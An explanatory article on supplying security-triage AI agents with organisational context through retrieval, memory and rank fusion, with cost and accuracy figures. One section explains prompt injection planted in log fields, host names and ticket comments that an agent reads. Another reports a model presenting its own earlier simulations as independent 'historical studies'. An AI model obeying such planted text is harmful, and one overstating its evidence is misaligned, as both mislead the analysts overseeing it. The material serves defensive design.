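# Giving AI agents lasting knowledge of an organisation through retrieval: methods, compute cost and prompt-injection risk

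## Why a language model does not know the organisation it works for

A large language model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to the text it is given. Companies now run these models as agents, which work in steps, calling tools and reading the results until they finish a task. An agent that works for a company needs organisational context, meaning facts such as which servers the company owns, who runs them, how staff handle an outage and what they changed last week. A model starts with almost none of these facts, so engineers store them outside the model and write software that finds the relevant ones and places them in the model's input, a process called retrieval.

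### What the weights hold

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's output is useful. Everything the model has learned is stored in these weights, which do not change after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that they stay the same even when a user tells the model in a chat that it did a good job.

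A model's knowledge of a firm therefore depends on what its training text contained. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, describe that text as web pages, books and technical documents, and argue that models trained on it lack both the expertise and the operational context that a security team needs. The models they name are Falcon, LLaMA and Mistral, so the claim about expertise is probably out of date. Even more capable models still lack the context, because details such as unpublished server names are not in their training text. Large companies do publish some information about themselves in annual reports, job adverts and conference talks, but it is patchy, and a model has no way to check whether it is still accurate.

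A language model's knowledge also stops at a cutoff date. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for its current Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. By December, such a model lacks about half a year of public events, as well as any recent changes within the organisation.

Vendors have reasons not to keep training their models. New training tends to overwrite what the weights already held, an effect called catastrophic forgetting that researchers first saw in toy models more than 35 years ago. Customers also want a product that behaves consistently. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," Gabe Goodhart of IBM says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, adding that a model which kept learning might behave differently for different users. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google published a method aimed at reducing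 forgetting, with a scheduled "sleep" phase in which a model moves what it learned during use into new parameters. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that the method beat ordinary further training at absorbing facts from documents. Even if Google ships it, a vendor could hardly put one customer's private tickets into weights that all its customers share.

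### Each call starts afresh

Models read and write text in tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates a token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens that one request can use. OpenAI counts input, output and intermediate reasoning towards that limit.

OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise says that developers always send the full conversation history. A chatbot seems to remember an earlier question because the software around it has sent that question again.

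An agent depends on this resending even more than a chatbot does. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a bare model, which takes one prompt and returns one response, with an agent, which repeatedly observes the current state, picks an action, carries it out and reasons over the result. For example, the first call contains the instructions and the task, and the model replies with a request to search some logs. The surrounding program runs the search, then makes a second call containing the instructions, the task, the model's request and the search results. By the tenth call, the input contains the whole investigation so far.

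OpenAI can store a conversation so that later requests can refer to it, and Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a thread for five minutes after its last request. The model still has to process the earlier text for each new request, and OpenAI bills all of it as input each time. Once the task ends and the program drops the transcript, the next task starts without it. Information that should last must be stored outside the model, where later sessions can retrieve it. Persistent context is organisational context that engineers keep in this way.

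### An alert at 03:10

Security work depends heavily on such facts. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its main tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects security logs, lets analysts search them and raises alerts. Albanese and colleagues report that a small company's SOC may see a few dozen alerts a day and a large company's tens of thousands, and that most are false alarms. The first stage of the work is triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examines a version in which each alert is either closed or passed to a more senior analyst.

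A fictional firm receives 2,000 alerts a day. One is for a backup account that logged on to a finance database at 03:10 from an unfamiliar host.

A capable model can interpret much of this alert from general knowledge. Backup accounts read whole databases and usually run at night, so the hour is unremarkable. Attackers like these accounts for the same reasons. The unfamiliar host may be a new backup server or a machine on which an intruder is using a stolen password. The alert doesn't show which, so the defensible verdict is "needs investigation". If the model returns this verdict for most of 2,000 alerts, analysts still have to investigate most of them.

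A weaker model may do worse and invent details. Albanese and colleagues tested an agent built on an open model of about 20 billion parameters on ten real tickets from a university security operations centre (SOC). The agent had access to the centre's security information and event management system (SIEM) and a public threat database. It found relevant threat intelligence for eight tickets. On the others, it sometimes invented internet addresses, file fingerprints or domain names, looked them up with its tools and wrote incorrect reports from the results. Ten tickets are too few to estimate how often this happens.

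Now give the model four facts from the firm's own records:

- The asset inventory lists the infrastructure team as the host's owner. The team registered it eight days ago as a backup server.
- The inventory puts the finance database in the highest class of importance, because it holds payroll and supplier payments.
- An approved change ticket moves the nightly backup of this database to the new host, starting tonight between 02:00 and 04:00.
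- Three weeks ago the same account set off the same alert when the team moved another database. An analyst rang the team and closed the case as a false positive.

Given these four facts, the logon is almost certainly harmless, and the agent can close the alert and cite the ticket as its reason. The ticket is the strongest evidence because it names the host, the database and the hour. The database's importance makes a mistake more serious, so the agent should check the ticket more carefully, but it doesn't indicate who logged on. The old case is the weakest evidence, since it only shows what the explanation was last time.

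If the infrastructure team had withdrawn the ticket at 17:00 the afternoon before because the new host had failed a test, the right verdict would be to escalate at once, even with every other fact unchanged. Nobody would have a reason to use the backup account from that machine, yet something on it would be reading payroll data in the middle of the night. The closed case, which gave mild support for closing the alert when the ticket was valid, would now be misleading because it resembles the new alert in everything except the reason it was harmless. An agent working from a copy of the ticket made at noon, before the withdrawal, would close the alert and cite a real ticket number.

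### Training the facts in

A firm can supply such facts by training the model further on its documents. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared this with retrieval, using three small models and questions about events of 2024, which happened after the models' training had ended. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

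| Method | Correct answers, range over three models |
|---|---|
| No help | 28–33% |
| Further training on the raw articles | 32–39% |
| Retrieval of four passages | 65–75% |
| Further training on questions and answers | 81–88% |

Training a model on the documents themselves achieved little. The higher score in the last row came from training on questions, which Yang and colleagues drew from the same event descriptions as the test questions, using a different model to write each set. This result shows that a model can absorb facts into its weights when somebody has prepared thousands of exercises about them. A firm would have to prepare new exercises whenever a server changed owner.

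Newer work has made the exercises easier to produce. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Georgia Tech had one language model write news articles, questions and sample answers about fictional future events, then trained other models on them. Google's Gemma 3 model answered 79% of questions correctly, against 54% with an existing method. But the trained models sometimes did worse on exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and a plain database lookup remained better for these. Organisational context consists largely of exact values, such as host names, ticket numbers and times. Further training is also unavailable for some leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

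### Putting everything in the window

The opposite approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and sends all the documents with every request. Context windows are now large enough to make this conceivable. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for each of its four current models, and GPT-6 Astra takes 1,050,000. A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words by Google's ratio. Google Cloud's *Long context* advises developers to start by "just putting all of the tokens into the context window", which avoids the risk of selecting the wrong documents. This may be enough for a firm with one short handbook.

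Price is one objection. If the fictional firm sent half a million tokens with each of its 2,000 daily alerts, it would pay $4,000 a day at Anthropic's list price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, before any discount for reusing earlier computation. The four facts above fit in under 1,000 tokens, which would bring the bill under $8 a day. The difference in price reflects a difference in computation. In *You don't need long context* (2026), serving three open models with a window of 256,000 tokens cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as serving them with 16,000.

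The other objection is that models read long inputs less reliably than short ones. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to one million tokens. Scores over the whole range averaged 24.3% lower than scores on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for one version of GLM-4.7. Scores fell most on finding passages and answering questions from them, and less on understanding code. Part of the average drop occurred because the test software cut the middle out of inputs that exceeded a model's context window, so models with short windows were missing some of the text.

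Longer inputs can reduce accuracy well below these limits too. In an October test in *General Decision Models* (2026), Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, scored 93.5% on examples of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000. Jev and two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, all made least use of evidence near the middle of the input, a weakness researchers had already described in 2024. Accuracy also depends on how difficult the question is. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 128,000 tokens. Several of the models did well on easier versions of its tasks, but performance collapsed for all of them as the tasks became harder.

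Most of these models are at least a generation behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and the losses may since have shrunk. The results have consistently pointed the same way, though, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls the million-token window "a marketing figure as much as a research result". In the case of the backup alert, the model could miss that the ticket was withdrawn, because the withdrawal is one status line somewhere in the middle of half a million tokens.

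### Fetching only what the task needs

Retrieval searches the stores for the few records that bear on the task and sends only those to the model. According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), long inputs work better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, while retrieval works better when the evidence is sparse and the search finds it. The evidence needed for triage is usually sparse, as with the alert that was settled by four records out of perhaps a million.

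Retrieval can make an agent perform worse if the search returns the wrong passages. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators*, removed the knowledge bases from six penetration-testing agents. Three of them then scored clearly higher, one rising from 42 to 57. Judging by the logs, passages that did not match the target had misled the agents. Those knowledge bases held general attack knowledge, much of which a strong model already has in its weights. A model has no such knowledge of a firm's asset inventory to fall back on, but a wrong record can mislead it in the same way.

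The two main forms of retrieval, knowledge-base search and agent memory, both predate the million-token context window. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020 for a model that looked up passages in an index of Wikipedia before it answered. Later systems of this kind search knowledge bases, which are documents and records that people or systems maintain. In 2023 Charles Packer and colleagues presented MemGPT, in which the model called functions to move text between its context window and outside storage. They borrowed the idea from operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk. Memory in today's agents, meaning notes that an agent writes for its own later use, works the same way.

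Accuracy alone would not explain why retrieval became usual. Much of its appeal to a company lies in how it handles four practical matters.

| | Further training | Everything in the window | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Facts date from the last training run | As current as the copy that the software loads | As current as the store, or live if the agent queries the source system |
| Deletion | No single place holds the fact; reliable removal means training again without it | Leave the document out of the next call | Delete the record and its entry in the search index |
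| Access rights | Anyone who can use the model may draw the fact out | The software must filter the whole bundle for each user | The search can return only what this user or agent may read |
| Citing sources | The weights keep no link to a document | The model can quote a passage if it finds the right one | Each passage can arrive with its source and date |

Retrieval offers these advantages only if the firm maintains it. A store that nobody updates is as stale as old weights, and a search that ignores permissions leaks restricted information. The other methods are still used. Further training suits habits that rarely change, such as the format of a report. A long context window helps once the search has found the right incident and the agent needs to read the whole file. Nie and colleagues' review of 100 papers on security agents lists both retrieval and direct insertion of material into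 the prompt among the common techniques.

### The bargain

All three methods feed the model text that somebody wrote, and retrieval does so while the agent is working, often from places that outsiders can reach. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow someone other than its operator or user. It works because instructions, alerts, logs and documents all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model can mistake a sentence in a log for an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the model. An attacker can choose the name of a machine they control, or may get text into the log by typing it as a user name at a logon prompt. The SIEM records this text, and the agent reads it during triage. A comment on a ticket or a note on a closed case can carry the same kind of text and stay there for months before an agent retrieves it. An agent without organisational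 context cannot tell a backup job from data theft. To provide that context, the firm must spend compute on the text in every call that includes it, and accept that some of the text may come from the intruder the agent is looking for.

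## Choosing what to store and keeping it correct

The four facts that settled the 03:10 alert came from three systems: the asset inventory, the change-ticket system and the archive of closed cases. Different teams run these systems, their contents change at different speeds, and not everyone is allowed to read all of them. Where an agent should get each fact and how long it can trust a copy depend on these differences.

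### What a security team needs on record

Many alerts, including the one for the backup logon, are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* calls benign triggers, meaning that the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment. Facts are worth storing if they distinguish permitted activity from the same activity by an intruder.

| Context | Authoritative source | How fast it goes out of date | Who should read it |
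|---|---|---|---|
| Assets and their importance | Asset inventory, or the cloud provider's own list; business owners set the importance | Cloud servers in hours, office servers in weeks, importance in about a year | IT staff and the SOC |
| Accounts and owners | Identity directory for accounts, personnel system for people | Daily, as people join, move and leave | The SOC sees names, roles and account status; other personnel data stays where it is |
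| Network layout | Network team's configuration records and address logs | Layout in months; which device holds an address, in hours | Network team and the SOC |
| Approved changes | Change-ticket system | Hours | Most IT staff |
| Procedures | The SOC's own runbooks (step-by-step instructions) | Months, or at once when a tool changes | The SOC only |
| Past incidents and dispositions (the recorded outcomes of alerts) | Case-management system | The history stays true, but it becomes a worse guide as systems change | The SOC, with tighter limits on cases about staff |

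The speeds are rough estimates. A firm can measure its own by comparing two exports of the same inventory taken a month apart. Even if only 3% of servers change owner each month, an unrefreshed copy will list the wrong owner for about one server in six after half a year.

*Project Plan*, a practitioner's list of context files for a SOC agent, names the team to ask for each one. The network team supplies address ranges, application owners describe the traffic they expect, and SOC staff list the alerts that harmless activity often sets off. In the plan's example triage rule, an alert is probably harmless if the source address is internal, the user is a known administrator, the target is a domain controller (a server that checks logons) and the time falls in a known patching window. This rule draws on four rows of the table and fails if any of them is stale. If the account list is a month old,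 for example, the rule would still trust the account of an administrator who left last week, even if an intruder is using it.

Some of the facts that decide cases aren't recorded in any system. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts and built a triage agent. Six other analysts later used the agent on 108 tickets. It labelled 40 of the alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule, which fires on the default address pattern of a Cloudflare service that makes a machine reachable through an encrypted tunnel. Each alert looked odd in isolation, but the analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices.

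A SOC can write this down for its agent as "Students often run tunnels on their own devices", which covers only one group of machines. The wording matters because a broader note, such as "Tunnel alerts are harmless", would also cover a tunnel from the payroll server.

Procedures need protection even when they look routine. Banstola and colleagues kept their agent's instructions private because the text reveals which sources the security operations centre (SOC) checks for each type of alert and when analysts give up a line of inquiry. An intruder could use this information to work out what the SOC is likely to miss.

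### Where to keep each kind

Facts that change within hours should stay in the system that owns them, and the agent should look them up there during each investigation. Change tickets are the clearest example. Addresses take more care to look up because networks assign them to devices for limited periods, so the agent has to find out which device held the address at 03:10, and then who owns that device. Banstola and colleagues' agent followed this chain through three systems. On 12 of the 108 tickets, its tools returned nothing, and analysts filled in the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand. An agent should treat an empty result as "unknown", because a failed search for a ticket looks the same as a missing ticket.

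Long documents that change slowly suit a searchable index, in which software splits the text into passages and the agent searches for the ones it needs. Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* covers its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates outages in online services. Microsoft advises customers to upload runbooks and escalation procedures but to connect the agent directly to wiki pages and other documents that change often. It also recommends reviewing uploaded documents every quarter, which is reasonable for a runbook but far too infrequent to keep a list of approved changes correct.

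The few facts that matter in nearly every case can go in an instruction file that the software loads at every start. The SRE Agent's file has a budget of about 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens. It holds a summary of the service and links to longer files on topics such as logs, deployment and team members, which the agent can open when needed. The tight budget makes sense because the customer pays to process this text in every call and a mistake in it can affect every case. For the fictional firm, the file should tell the agent to read the current change ticket before closing any logon alert on a database, but it should not list the ticket numbers.

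Other questions are about connections, such as which databases a backup account can reach and which teams own them. A graph stores each account, host, database and team as a node and each relation as a link, so software can follow the links and return the whole chain. Graphs suit questions about access paths and dependencies, but they take a lot of upkeep because one wrong link makes every answer that relies on it wrong. Of the 100 papers on security agents that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 57 described some form of long-term memory and only 10 described a graph. A firm that cannot keep a graph current can often get the same answer from a few live lookups, one after another.

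Memory written by the agent should hold what no other system records, such as which lookup settled a case and which leads wasted time. After a conversation has been inactive for thirty minutes, Microsoft's SRE Agent extracts the symptoms, the root cause, and which steps worked and which did not. When a new problem arises, it prioritises past sessions on the same resource. Each stored insight links to the conversation that produced it. Microsoft also runs a background service that periodically compares insights from past conversations and incidents and revises them.

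Parts of this design would need to change for a SOC. Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview*, an earlier page, explains that all users of an agent share its saved memories, and warns customers not to store passwords or other sensitive data there. A SOC would also have to keep investigations of the firm's own staff out of such a memory. The page notes that the agent benefits from its insights whether or not anyone reviews them. This lack of review is more dangerous for attacks than for outages. Somebody notices when a remembered repair is wrong because the service stays down, but if an agent closes a real attack as harmless, nothing visible happens and the stored case looks like a success.

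### Turning a closed case into a memory

Suppose the ticket was valid and the agent closed the 03:10 alert. The new host will run the backup every night, so the same alert may fire tomorrow. If the agent stores the right information in memory, it could avoid repeating most of the work.

To extract knowledge, a model first reads the finished investigation and writes short candidate statements. "Backup logons to the finance database are harmless" is too broad, because it would also cover logons made with a stolen password. "This host runs the nightly backup of the finance database under this ticket" is narrow enough to check. The disposition needs the same care, because analysts use "false positive" both when a rule misfires and when it correctly detects something the firm has authorised. The rule needs repair only if it misfired, and an authorisation can later end.

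Software then checks each statement against the tool results from the investigation. Banstola and colleagues' agent once named a suspicious subdomain that appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result, and a plain text search would catch such an error. The search would miss another error they describe, in which the agent reported a malware sample as though it were on the host, when the alert had only linked to it as background reading. The sample's fingerprint was in the ticket, so only a reader who understood why it was there could reject the statement.

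The analysts' closing reports don't reliably show how certain a verdict was. On 26 of the 108 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's stated doubt before filing the report. The analysts may have had good reasons, but a memory built only from the reports would record all 26 verdicts as firm.

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent includes a person in the checking step. An analyst who overrules the agent can explain why in plain language. The software turns the explanation into a lesson, shows the analyst a preview, and checks that the lesson is relevant and does not conflict with earlier feedback. Each piece of feedback is marked "in use", "not in use" or "conflict", and a security administrator can reject it later. Its successor, the *Security Alert Triage Agent*, also handles identity and cloud alerts, but it learns from feedback only on email and collaboration alerts, so it could not yet learn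 from a database logon.

The next step is merging, in which the software finds stored records about the same account, host or database and decides how the new statement affects them. This is hard when the new fact undermines an old one without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts from daily life, such as a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

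Memory software alone did not solve the problem. When new evidence arrived, a tool called LightMem found the matching old record among its top three results in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those records for an update. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that checks old records when it stores new evidence. For each affected record, a model selects whether to keep it, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. The prototype also searches related topics, since moving house can invalidate stored facts about a commute. With the old and small GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The same team designed the test and the prototype, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The problem also occurs in a SOC. For example, a ticket that retires the old backup server makes the memory "backups come from that server" stale without mentioning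 that memory.

Each record needs two timestamps, one for when the fact became true and one for when the agent learned it. These differ when, for example, the agent reads a ticket hours after it was approved. An investigator who later asks why the agent closed a case needs to know what the agent had read when it closed the case.

The expiry date should depend on how fast that kind of fact changes. Microsoft's *Manage Security Copilot agents* describes feedback that influences every later run until someone removes it. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, an analyst tells the phishing agent that mail from a certain domain comes from the firm's training vendor and is not phishing unless the link leads to malware. This exception is sensible, but if the firm changes vendor next year, it will remain in force unless somebody remembers to remove it. An expiry date would require somebody to confirm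 that it still applies.

When a new fact contradicts an old one, the old record should stop appearing in the agent's ordinary searches. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and a question, and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters fell to 87.8% and the smaller, older Qwen2.5 to 44.6%. The obsolete facts were often true in the real world and the replacements were invented, so the models' general knowledge favoured the wrong answer. The drop may be smaller for facts about a private server, where models have no such knowledge, and for larger models, but hiding the old record is still an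 easy precaution.

The old fact should be kept, because the new one may turn out to be wrong. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a client's budget that rises from $30,000 to $50,000 until the user retracts the change a week later. Software that had overwritten the first figure could not restore it. *MoM* therefore keeps the current value and every earlier one, and records where each came from and what it replaced. *PACMI* (2026) adds links between records that depend on one another. If the infrastructure team withdraws a change ticket, software can use these links to find every memory based on it.

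For the backup case, the finished record could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | Host BKP-07 runs the nightly backup of the finance database with the account svc-backup, between 02:00 and 04:00 |
| Applies to | This host, account, database and time window only |
| Disposition | Rule correct, activity authorised |
| Evidence | Change ticket CHG-2291, status "approved" when read at 03:14; inventory entry for BKP-07 |
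| Source case | Alert 88213, session 5107; the agent closed it and an analyst confirmed it at 09:20 |
| True from | 2 December 2026, 02:00 |
| Learned | 2 December 2026, 03:14 |
| Expires | 1 January 2027, or as soon as the ticket or inventory entry changes |
| Check before use | Read the ticket and the inventory entry again |
| Replaces | Record 0233, "BKP-03 runs this backup" (kept, inactive) |
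| Status | Active |
| Readers | SOC |

The "check before use" field is the most useful part of the record. When the alert fires again, the agent uses it to find where to look, then gets the current facts from the source systems. Two lookups replace a full investigation. If someone has withdrawn the ticket in the meantime, the check fails and the agent investigates from the beginning.

### Learning from past dispositions in bulk

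A firm with thousands of closed cases can also turn them into a written procedure, which *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) calls a skill. The skill is about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long and contains core principles, a triage strategy, lessons from experience and edge cases. The agent reads it with each alert and recommends dismissing or escalating the alert. REFINE looks for the most accurate skill among those with which the agent escalates every real threat in the tuning set (100% recall), because a missed intrusion does far more harm than a false alarm left in the queue.

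For each type of alert, the method uses 100 past alerts with the analysts' dispositions:

1. A model reads all 100 and writes a first version of the skill.
2. The software picks five alerts, preferring threats that the current version missed and then harmless alerts that it escalated.
3. The agent triages these five, and a model revises the skill in the light of the mistakes, up to three times.
4. If a revision catches every threat among the five, the software tests it on all 100. It keeps a pool of versions that are strong on different alerts, picks one and returns to step 2.
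5. After 1,000 trial judgements, the software releases the most accurate version that caught every threat among the 100. If there is none, people triage all alerts of this type.

Chen and colleagues made recall a fixed requirement because small edits can have large effects. In one run, a new rule about trusted programs raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but made the agent miss two of the eight threats. A method that traded recall against accuracy might have accepted this edit.

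Chen and colleagues tuned skills for four types of alert from a large company's SOC, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2, and tested each on 150 later alerts. The table shows averages over three runs. The shares of harmless alerts closed are calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Type of alert | Threats among the later alerts | Later threats caught | Harmless alerts closed, tuning set | Harmless alerts closed, later alerts |
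|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 100% | 56% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on hosts | 60 | 81% | 61% | 76% |
| Access to stored Windows credentials | 19 | 100% | 90% | 47% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 5 | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The agent caught every threat in the old alerts, and it did the same on new alerts for three of the four types. On the fourth, suspicious programs, it caught about 48 of 60 threats (80%). Two rival methods that tune for accuracy without a recall requirement caught 49% and 58%. The same model with no skill caught 77%, so REFINE gained about two threats, while the rival methods made the model worse. The result for attackers' servers is weak evidence because there were only five threats, and an agent that misses one in three would still catch all five about 13% of the time.

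The drop on credential alerts shows the effect of stale context. About 88% of the harmless later alerts came from programs absent from the tuning set, such as new security tools and staff applications. The skill correctly dismissed 87.5% of alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. It escalated the rest, which is the safer mistake but would have made extra work for analysts. A live list of approved software might resolve many such alerts without new tuning.

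Chen and colleagues propose retuning when a spot check finds a threat among the closed alerts, or when accuracy falls significantly. Each round uses only the most recent alerts. An address that once needed escalation may be harmless after the firewall has blocked it, but a rule built on old alerts would keep sending it to analysts. The drawback is that a rare attack last seen a year ago can be missing from the tuning set.

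A more fundamental limit is that the labels are the analysts' own decisions. If an analyst closed an intrusion as harmless, REFINE treats closing it as correct, and the miss does not lower the 100% recall. Chen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the alerts or the labels.

### When a wrong record becomes a precedent

Outdated ownership records are usually the easiest fault to spot. Typical signs are an owner whose account no longer works, a contact who replies that another team took over the system, or an inventory entry older than the latest change ticket for the same host. Comparing the inventory with the identity directory every night finds many of these records. Until someone corrects the entry, the software should mark the owner as unknown, because an agent may otherwise accept a former owner's word that activity on the system is legitimate.

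When records conflict, the agent can close an alert on one run and escalate the same alert on the next, depending on which record the search ranked first. The firm can prevent much of this by deciding in advance which source the agent should trust for each kind of fact. At the fictional firm, the agent would rely on the ticket system for whether a change has approval and on the directory for whether an account is active, even when a stored memory conflicts with them.

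A wrong disposition is harder to notice because later closures based on it appear to confirm it. If the agent in the 03:10 case relied on the noon copy of the withdrawn ticket and closed the alert, the store now records a false positive for this account, host and database. When the intruder logs on again the next night, the agent finds a past case that matches in every detail and closes the new alert because of it. After ten nights, the store holds ten matching closures, which look like strong evidence but all rest on one outdated copy of a ticket. This can happen without anyone planting false records. A later section covers deliberate planting, which exploits the same weakness.

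Models can make the repetition look like stronger evidence than it is. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses whether new generators and large consumers can connect to an electricity grid. The agent runs simulations, stores the results and receives the relevant ones in later prompts. Shamseldein observed the model citing a result from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies", as though separate work had confirmed its answer. In response, Shamseldein added a caveat that the stored results came from earlier simulations in the current session, and an instruction to prefer fresh simulations for new questions. Shamseldein does not report how often the error occurred before or after this change. The agent also keeps results across sessions, so a fixed caveat will be wrong for some of them. If every record has a session number, as in the backup example,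 the software can describe each one correctly.

A triage agent that works through a night's queue in one session could make the same mistake by closing three similar alerts and citing the first two as precedents for the third. To prevent this, the software can trace each precedent back to its original evidence and count the ten closures above as one. It can also require the agent to support each closure with at least one fact read from a source system during the current investigation.

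Some warning signs are visible in the case records: the share of closures for one rule climbs although nobody has changed the rule, the agent makes fewer lookups per case, or its explanations cite little besides earlier closures. Random spot checks can miss a recurring mistake for weeks. Suppose the agent closes 1,600 of the firm's 2,000 daily alerts and analysts recheck 2% of them, or 32 a day. A mistake that recurs once a night has about a 45% chance of being caught within 30 nights. Reviewing precedents based on reuse is faster. The third time the agent relies on a precedent, an analyst works the case again from the source systems, without seeing the earlier verdict. In the example, this would expose the intruder on the fourth night, counting the original alert as the first. The analyst can then follow the links from the bad record to every closure that relied on it and reopen those cases.

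## Retrieving the right facts during an investigation

A correct record helps only if the agent finds it while working on the alert. The 03:10 alert gives the agent four details to search with: the account svc-backup, the host BKP-07, the finance database and the time. The agent must find out whether this host may use this account on this database tonight. It can look up tickets and inventory entries by name in their own systems, but it has to search an index for runbooks, past cases and analysts' notes. That search takes several steps, and any of them can miss the right passage.

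### Turning documents into two ranked lists

Before any alert arrives, software splits each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred tokens, because whole runbooks would fill the context window with irrelevant steps. If a runbook lists host names under the heading "Retired servers" and a cut separates the heading from the names, the names look like a list of working servers. Cutting at headings and repeating the title and heading in every passage prevents this. The software should also attach the source, date and permitted readers to each passage, because later steps need them.

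An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These models are small. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, used five with between 22 and 596 million parameters, and the smallest writes 384 numbers for each text. When the alert arrives, the same model turns the agent's question into a vector, and the software ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

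cosine(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the vector of the question, d is the vector of a passage, and |q| is the length of q, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 1 means both vectors point in the same direction. For example, with vectors of two numbers, a question at (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.99 to a passage at (2, 3) and 0.14 to a passage at (3, −1).

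Vector search can find a passage about "scheduled copy jobs" for a question that uses the word "backup". It is much worse at telling names apart. BKP-07 and BKP-03 occur in the same kinds of sentence, so an embedding model gives them nearly the same vector, although one is the new backup server and the other is the old one.

Keyword search matches the words themselves. Its usual formula is BM25, which *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) applies to aviation rules. Each word of the question adds the following to a passage's score:

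IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

IDF is a weight that is higher for rarer words, f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average length. The setting k₁ controls how much repetition counts, and b controls how much length counts. With k₁ at 0.9, the value Chauhan and Agarwal used, three mentions in a passage of average length count 1.46 times as much as one, and further mentions can never raise this above 1.9 times. Few passages contain "BKP-07", so the name has a high weight and largely decides the ranking. This works only if the software keeps the name whole. If it splits text at punctuation, it stores "bkp" and "07" separately, and every note about BKP-03 matches half the name.

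### How the wrong note can win

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1 and BM25 has no upper limit. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) therefore describes reciprocal rank fusion as the standard method. It ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + vector rank)

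The constant 60 keeps a single first-place ranking from deciding the result. Chauhan and Agarwal surveyed software documentation in September 2026 and found that Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain either recommend this method or offer it as the only option.

Suppose that two notes in the fictional firm's index match the agent's question:

| Note | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Merged score |
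|---|---|---|---|
| "BKP-07 takes over the finance backup from BKP-03" | 1 | 20 | 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289 |
| "Backup accounts often log on to databases at night" | 5 | 4 | 1/65 + 1/64 = 0.0310 |

The general note ranks above the note naming the host, even though it would be just as true of an intruder with a stolen password. The note naming the host would have to rank eighth or better in the vector search to outrank it.

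Short lists make the problem worse. The system in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) takes 15 candidates from each search, merges them and returns five. There, the note naming the host would drop out of the vector list and score only 1/61, or 0.0164. It would then rank below every note that appears on both lists, even one in last place on each, which scores 0.0267. Changing the weights puts it ahead of the general note only if keyword search gets at least about 94% of the weight. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) gives keyword search one tenth of the weight, which may suit physics papers but would be a poor default for a security team.

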